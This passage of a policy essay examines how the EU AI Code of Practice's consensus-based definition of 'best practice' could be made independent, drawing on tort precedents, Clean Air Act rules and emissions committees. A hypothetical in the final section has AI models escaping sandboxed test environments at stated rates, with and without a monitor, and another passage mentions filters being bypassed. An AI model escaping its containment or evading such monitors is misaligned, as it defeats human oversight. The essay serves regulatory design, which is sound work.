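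EU law guarantees a place in standard-setting to organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests, and the EU helps to fund them. They have no vote, but they can argue in the working groups, where members try to reach consensus, and participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that this had made a difference. Even a committee with an industry majority therefore gives outsiders more of a role than the Code's definition of best practice, which gives them none.

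### What outsiders can do under the Code

Independent evaluators have the strongest position. Before releasing a model, a signatory must have qualified outsiders test it, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or the company searched early enough and found nobody suitable. ALLAI considers both exceptions problematic, because similar models can pose different risks depending on who uses them and how. After release, the company must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. No company in SaferAI's study had promised evaluators the freedom to publish without interference, so the Code goes further on this point than the companies' own frameworks.

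Suppose every provider considers a certain filter the best protection against requests for help with a pathogen, and an independent team finds a way around it that works four times out of ten and publishes the result. If the result materially undermines a company's argument that its model is acceptably safe, the company must update its report to the AI Office, and the Office may conclude that the filter isn't robust enough to be "appropriate". But the filter is still best practice as long as the providers know of nothing they consider better. Even if the team publishes a better filter, best practice changes only when providers accept that it is better.

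A signatory to the Code may consult affected people but doesn't have to. The Code lists lay interviews, surveys and community consultations as possible ways to gather information about a risk, alongside web searches and market analyses, and "frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders" as a possible way to monitor a model after release. A signatory that only searched the web and read the literature could comply if this was enough for the risk in question. When signatories do consult people, the purpose is to learn how models affect them, and the Code has no provision for asking them whether a safeguard is good enough. A framework must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outside input affects the decision to go ahead with a model, so a signatory may state that outside input has no effect.

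The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts set up under the AI Act, has a firmer but narrow role. When signatories list possible risks, they must take into account relevant information from the panel, the AI Office, and other bodies the Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the international network of government AI safety institutes. The panel could make companies consider a danger they had overlooked, but the measure gives it no authority to decide which safeguard against that danger is best.

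These groups can change what counts as best practice only if providers come to agree with them. They have more influence over the state of the art, which depends on the forefront of research, and over the AI Office's judgement of what is appropriate.

Outsiders can also challenge the Code itself. A member of the European Parliament complained to the European Ombudswoman, who then asked the Commission about possible discrepancies between the Code and the Act (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). Her inquiry opened on 19 February 2026 and concerns records of the energy used to develop models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. Someone could bring a similar complaint that the glossary lets companies define too much of their own legal duty. The Ombudswoman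 could recommend a change but could not order the Commission to make one.

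## Which checks or other definitions could keep the benchmark independent?

A law can take industry practice into account without letting providers decide what is safe. It can treat that practice as evidence and let a judge decide, or base the benchmark on the best performers instead of on what everyone accepts. It can also leave the decision to a committee or a regulator, or limit the risk directly. Other industries have used most of these arrangements for decades, and all of the arrangements have weaknesses.

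### Judges who can overrule an industry

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale blew up the next day, and two barges were lost off New Jersey with their cargo. Four other tows had put in at the breakwater, partly because of a weather report. The crews of the two tugs missed the radio forecasts because the only radios on board were their personal sets, which didn't work.

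In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 appeal judgment excerpted by Whitney, Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable even though only one line in the trade supplied radios. A suitable radio cost little and was reasonably reliable. Hand accepted that common practice is usually a fair measure of prudence, but he said a whole industry may be slow to adopt a new device and "may never set its own tests".

The judgment is famous for its remark that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission", but Hand didn't need that principle to decide the case. Some tugs already had radios, so he could decide that their owners were right. This narrower reasoning may be more useful for AI, because a victim's lawyer would need to point to only one provider that used a cheap and effective safeguard, not a majority.

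The Supreme Court of Washington State went further in 1974 and held eye doctors negligent even though they had followed their profession's usual practice. Barbara Helling had seen the doctors since 1959, but they first measured her eye pressure in October 1968, when she was 32 and glaucoma had already destroyed most of her field of vision. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them has the disease. Hunter (1974), in *Helling v. Carey*, wrote for the majority that the doctors should have tested her anyway, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

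The decision also shows what can go wrong when judges do this. The court considered the one patient whom the test would have saved and did not work out what testing everyone would involve. Suppose the test cost $10 and gave a false alarm in 2% of healthy patients. Finding one case would cost $250,000 and mean recalling about 500 healthy people. That may well be worth it to save someone's sight, but a court should at least calculate it. Justice Utter, who agreed with the result, was uneasy about calling doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He thought the court was imposing something close to liability without fault.

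Washington's legislature tried to undo the *Helling* decision a year later. Its original bill measured doctors by the skill and care "practiced" by others in the profession, but the legislature changed "practiced" to "possessed" before passing it. Horowitz (1979), writing for the majority in *Gates v. Jensen*, held that the *Helling* rule had therefore survived. Eye doctors possessed the skill to carry out two further glaucoma tests, even if they customarily didn't. Two judges objected that changing one word could not defeat the statute's purpose.

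English courts started with a test much closer to the definition in the Code's glossary. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs, and the patient suffered fractures. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital. This test is looser than the Code's definition, because a responsible minority is enough and the practice doesn't have to be the best.

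The House of Lords tightened the Bolam test for medical negligence in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a case about a two-year-old boy who suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to attend him. The Lords held that the experts' opinion must have a logical basis, and that in rare cases a judge may reject a professional view that does not withstand analysis. The claim still failed because the experts who supported the doctor had defensible reasons. The words "objectively and reasonably" in the third draft of the EU's Code would have served the same purpose, but the final definition of best practice omits them.

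An AI provider might get less deference than a doctor. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported American decisions and found that compliance with a standard almost never settles a case. They note that courts mostly reserve the deferential professional test for self-regulating professions such as medicine, whereas nobody needs a licence to build an AI model. They also explain that judges respect custom because it reflects what an industry has learned from long experience. A new custom in a new industry has little experience behind it, while an eye doctor in 1968 could at least appeal to decades of practice.

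Other legal scholars have begun to apply Hand's reasoning directly to AI. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that the availability of safety logs and risk assessments creates a duty to act on them, just as the availability of radios created a duty to listen to forecasts. On this view, a provider whose own tests revealed a danger could not excuse itself by showing that competitors ignored similar results.

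In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main form of liability for developers because it can adapt to a technology with so many uses. But he warns that liability gives companies a reason not to investigate or disclose harm, and the public depends heavily on these same companies to discover the risks. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment might also take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive it.

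Finding witnesses could be difficult too. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the independent testing organisations, and that some may still own shares in those companies. He proposes that if a model behaves in a clearly unacceptable way, the victim should be able to take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

One of Ramakrishnan's suggestions is to write the *Hooper* reasoning into a statute. A developer that wrongfully caused a catastrophe would owe extra damages or penalties, and its directors could be personally liable, if it had omitted a specific precaution that at least one comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. This rule needs no consensus, but it applies only after a catastrophe, and Ramakrishnan concludes that regulation in advance is urgently necessary. In 2024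 he had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for regulating AI by building on tort law instead, but he changed his mind because highly dangerous abilities are now emerging.

### The average of the best five

Section 112 of the US Clean Air Act, which regulates toxic emissions from factories and other sources, uses industry practice as a benchmark without relying on the industry's opinion. For each category of source, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must require the greatest reduction it considers achievable, taking cost into account. But the law also sets a minimum reduction based on measured performance, and the EPA can't require less to save companies money.

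For existing sources, the floor is the average emission limit achieved by the best-performing 12% in a category of at least 30 sources, or by the best five in a smaller category. A new source must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar source.

SaferAI's risk governance scores, discussed earlier, are the AI industry's closest equivalent to emission readings. The five best of the twelve companies scored 49%, 38%, 35%, 25% and 23%, an average of 34%.

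| Benchmark | Governance score | Companies below it |
|---|---|---|
| Median company | About 20% | 6 of 12 |
| Average of the best five (the rule for existing plants) | 34% | 9 of 12 |
| Best single company (the rule for new plants) | 49% | 11 of 12 |

The formula would require considerably more than the typical company has promised. But three companies already exceed the lower floor, so companies could not call that floor impossible to meet. If a regulator applied the new-plant rule to each criterion separately instead of to whole companies, it would get the peer ceiling of 75%.

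The formula works less well in a very small industry. Five plants are a small share of a category of 29, but five companies are 42% of a group of twelve AI companies, so a company that scores 23% counts as one of the best. If the category contained only the five companies with the most capable models, the best five would include all of them and the floor would fall to about 25%. A legislature that copied the formula for AI would do better to use the best two, which average between 43% and 44% among the twelve.

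A rule that is stricter for new sources would also have to define "new". A power station runs for decades, but an AI provider may release several models a year. If each model counted as a new source, every provider would soon have to match the best one in the industry. If only new companies counted, they would face a stricter rule than the established companies they hope to compete with.

Leading companies could still lower the minimum before the regulator sets it. If Anthropic's score dropped from 49% to 29%, the average of the best five would fall from 34% to 30%. Once the EPA has turned an average into a rule, however, the number stays fixed, and a company that cuts its safeguards breaks the law even if every competitor cuts theirs too. But a fixed rule can go out of date. The EPA must review each standard at least every eight years, about twice as long as ChatGPT has existed.

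The Act also has a provision that might reduce the incentive to hold back a costly safeguard. In the larger categories, the EPA leaves out of the average any plant that has only recently reached the strictest emission rate, so an owner can try the newest technology without immediately raising the floor for everyone. An AI law could give early adopters a similar grace period, long enough for them to benefit from being first.

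Measurement is the biggest obstacle to using the formula for AI. An instrument in a chimney gives the same reading whoever owns it, but a governance score is a judgement about a text. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. They gave Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Both results could be right, because AI Lab Watch looked at more than the written frameworks. But a regulator would have to choose a method before identifying the best five companies, and that choice could change which companies qualified.

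Giving the score legal consequences would also change what it measures. Factories can't lower their emissions by describing them better, but AI companies would hire people to write frameworks that satisfied the 65 criteria.

Congress had a similar problem with pollution that escapes through cracks and doors. Where measuring emissions is impractical, the EPA may require particular equipment or working practices instead, and a company may use an alternative if it proves that the alternative works at least as well. For coke ovens, which bake coal for steelmaking, the Clean Air Act sets limits that an inspector can check by counting. No more than 8% of the doors may leak, and visible smoke may last no more than 16 seconds each time workers load an oven. AI regulators could set similar limits on the share of standard attacks that get past a filter or the number of minutes before somebody responds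 to an alert. Such measures won't always capture what matters most, but different inspectors would get the same result.

### A committee with industry in the room

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 requires large industrial plants to operate in line with "best available techniques", and a committee decides which techniques qualify. The directive defines "best" as most effective in protecting the environment as a whole, and "available" as developed on a scale that makes a technique economically and technically viable in the sector. Neither definition depends on whether plant operators accept the technique.

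An office of the European Commission in Seville convenes a working group for each sector, with members from national governments, industry and environmental organisations. The group collects data from real plants and compares techniques, and the office drafts a reference document. National governments then vote on its conclusions, which include ranges of permitted emissions. After the Commission adopts the conclusions, authorities have four years to update existing plants' permits to match. A plant can get an exemption if the cost of complying would be disproportionate to the environmental benefit.

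For AI, the equivalent would be a group in which providers, independent evaluators, government institutes and civil society compared safeguards using the same evidence. Providers would still supply data and explain what is workable, which they are best placed to do. The AI Office could use its power to request information they left out, and a public authority would adopt the result.

The process has produced binding limits for many industries, but it is slow. The review for large power plants began in 2011, and the Commission adopted the conclusions in 2017, which gave existing plants until 2021 to comply. In January 2021 the EU's General Court annulled the conclusions because the Commission had used the wrong voting rule, and the Commission had to adopt them again. A frontier model released in the first year of such a review would be obsolete long before the review ended.

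Membership doesn't guarantee balance either. In *Smoke and Mirrors* (2015), Greenpeace counted 352 members in the working group for large power plants, of whom 183 worked for the companies concerned or their lobby groups, including some who sat in national delegations. Greenpeace was campaigning for stricter limits, and a head count doesn't measure influence. The industry evidently didn't get everything it wanted, because Euracoal, the association of European coal producers, challenged the final conclusions in court. Still, anyone designing such a committee for AI should expect the same imbalance, since the companies can afford to send more people.

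Authorities had often set permit limits at the lenient end of the allowed range. The 2024 revision of the directive also requires them to set the strictest limits that the particular plant can achieve. An AI committee that published a range of acceptable safeguards would need a similar rule, or providers would choose the cheapest ones.

### Regulators and licensed verifiers

A regulator could also decide for itself what counts as state of the art, as the Kalkar judges expected public authorities to do for reactors. The AI Office can already find an accepted practice unsuitable for a particular risk. It could also publish a list of methods it considers inadequate, as earlier drafts of the Code envisaged for evaluations.

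The Commission has a stronger, unused power to lay down common rules in place of a code that the AI Office considers inadequate. Using it now would be awkward, because the Office assessed the present Code as adequate in August 2025 and would have to explain what had changed. The Commission may also give a code "general validity" across the EU. The effect is disputed, but it might make the Code the only accepted way to show compliance. If the Commission did this without first changing the glossary, providers that never signed would also come under a definition based on consensus.

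The Scientific Panel could supply some of the expertise. For instance, the AI Office could ask it once a year whether each widely used safeguard still withstood the published attacks, and publish the answer. A small group of outsiders could answer that much more easily than they could identify the best safeguard in the world.

The weakness of this approach is that an understaffed regulator may have to ask the companies what to think, which would make industry consensus the standard in practice even if the law doesn't say so. A regulator can also become timid or come under political pressure. Secrecy also limits what it can achieve in public, as with the American government's classified benchmark.

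Some proposals would use private verifiers to make up for the shortage of public staff. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government authorise and supervise private bodies, which would certify developers that opt in. Certification would protect developers from tort claims over harm that users caused by misusing their models. The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, or breaches of statutes such as consumer protection law.

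Companies would join for the protection, but it also removes a check. While a developer is certified, a judge in Hand's position could no longer find its verifier's standard too low, at least in a misuse case. The proposal offers weaker versions. For harms above a certain threshold, for example, it could replace full protection with a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. The proposal concedes that some companies might not join on these terms. That risk seems worth accepting, because a mistaken certificate matters most when the harm is largest.

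A market for certificates also encourages leniency if each company chooses and pays its own verifier. A verifier that charges the same fee as its rivals but fails half as many applicants will win most of the business, and the rivals will feel pressure to relax their standards. The government could prevent this by assigning verifiers to companies at random and paying them from a levy on the whole industry. It could also withdraw a verifier's licence if the models it had certified kept failing later tests.

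Verifiers also need guaranteed access. Ramakrishnan notes that outside testers currently depend on the voluntary cooperation of the companies they test, which gives them a strong reason not to antagonize those companies. A legal right to enter and test would protect their independence more than a code of ethics would.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios (December 2026).

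Sacks's objection deserves an answer even from supporters of the plan, because Anthropic could probably afford permanent evaluators more easily than a smaller rival could. But the power to block training would also apply to Anthropic, and it would take the final decision away from every company. The objection would be much stronger if the evaluators used Anthropic's own methods as the required test for everyone. Outside testing makes the measurement independent, but someone still has to decide which result is good enough. If the answer is "whatever the leading providers achieve", industry consensus still sets the benchmark, only at a later stage.

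### A limit on the risk itself

The Clean Air Act also provides for cases where even the best existing safeguards are not enough. After the EPA sets standards based on the best performers, it must assess the remaining risk. If emissions from a category of plants still give the most exposed person an extra lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more, the agency must set a further standard within eight years of the first. That standard must provide "an ample margin of safety to protect public health", regardless of what other plants achieve.

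The EPA must act when the risk reaches one in a million, but it may permit a higher risk. Under a 1989 policy, which the Act preserves, it generally treats a risk of up to about one in 10,000 as acceptable and then considers whether it can reasonably reduce the risk further.

Between 1970 and 1990 the Clean Air Act relied on health-based limits alone, and the EPA set them for only seven pollutants. Scientists disagreed about what each substance did at low doses, and a strict reading of the law might have closed whole industries. Congress therefore told the agency to first require what the best plants could do, and then calculate the remaining risk. A legislature that wanted an absolute limit for AI could follow the same order, which would give the public some protection while experts argued about what the limit should be.

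A limit for AI would also have to account for the number of providers. Suppose the law allowed each one a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster that killed more than a thousand people. With ten providers, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 1 in 1,000 each year and about 1% over a decade. If the public would tolerate only a tenth of that, each provider's limit would have to be ten times stricter, and it would have to tighten further whenever a new provider entered the market.

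Nobody could check compliance with such a limit by waiting for disasters, but testers can test for smaller, more frequent failures. To be 95% confident that a safeguard fails less than once in 100 attempts, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts without a failure. For less than once in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of attack that the testers tried, and a determined attacker will look for another kind.

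Companies have a poor record of keeping numerical limits they set for themselves, whereas they could not drop a limit set by law. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. xAI's Grok 4 model, released the month before, exceeded the draft's threshold on tests of hacking ability.

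Uncertainty is a serious objection to absolute limits, but it is also an objection to relying on industry practice. A regulator who approves a safeguard because competitors use it has accepted some level of risk without knowing what it is. With an explicit limit, the public at least knows what level the regulator was aiming for and can argue that it is too high.

### Three ways to rewrite "best practice"

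A drafter could build several of these ideas into the Code's glossary. To compare their effects, suppose eight providers test new models in isolated computer environments. All eight use the same kind of software barrier to keep models off the internet, and six call it the best method. One of the other two also runs an independent monitor that cuts the connection when a model behaves suspiciously, which adds 3% to the cost of testing. A government institute tests both arrangements and publishes the results. Models escaped in 12 of 200 runs with the barrier alone and in 1 of 200 with the monitor added.

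If agreement among six of eight providers is enough, the barrier counts as best practice under the present definition. The institute's results don't affect that status until the providers change their minds, although the AI Office could still decide that the barrier isn't suitable for the risk.

The mildest change would add a condition like the one in *Bolitho*, so that best practice would mean *what providers accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk, provided that their view has a logical basis and is consistent with the published evidence*. The barrier would no longer qualify, because the institute found something that works much better at little extra cost. But the monitor would not qualify either, since most providers haven't accepted it. A signatory would have to defend its choice as state of the art or more innovative, and the seven without a monitor would find that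 hard. They might reply that the institute set up the barrier badly, and the AI Office would need someone with the expertise to judge whether it did.

A more demanding definition would draw on the *Hooper* judgment and the word "possessed" in the Washington statute. It would define best practice as *the most protective practice that a comparable provider uses, or that providers have the skill and means to use, unless a signatory shows that another practice protects equally well*. The monitor would become best practice as soon as the AI Office knew about it. It would remain so even if the pioneer abandoned it to save money, because providers would still possess the skill. But one company's expensive practice could become everyone's duty before anyone had checked that it helped. The institute's trial provides that check for the monitor, so the drafter might also require the practice to have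 passed an independent test.

The last version would take the decision away from the providers. Best practice would mean *a practice that the AI Office lists as among the most effective available, after hearing the Scientific Panel, providers and other affected groups, and that keeps the risk below a limit set by the Office*. If the Office had not yet considered the monitor, nothing would change for the seven other companies, which is the usual weakness of lists. If the Office had listed the monitor but allowed no more than one escape in 1,000 runs, even the pioneer would fall short. It might have to disconnect its test machines from any outside network. It would also need about 3,000 runs without an escape to show with 95% confidence that it had met the limit, far more than the institute's 200.

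| Definition of best practice | The barrier alone | The barrier with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Present glossary | Qualifies, if six of eight are enough | Does not qualify |
| Acceptance that withstands the evidence | Does not qualify | Does not qualify until providers accept it |
| Most protective practice in use or within providers' ability | Does not qualify | Qualifies |
| AI Office list with a risk limit of 1 in 1,000 | Does not qualify | Does not qualify at 1 escape in 200 |

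The AI Office could probably introduce the mildest version through guidance, because signatories have agreed to read the chapter in light of its purpose, and accepting a practice without regard to the evidence does little to reduce risk. The other two conflict with the words "accepted amongst providers", so they would require an amendment to the Code, which any signatory could refuse to sign.
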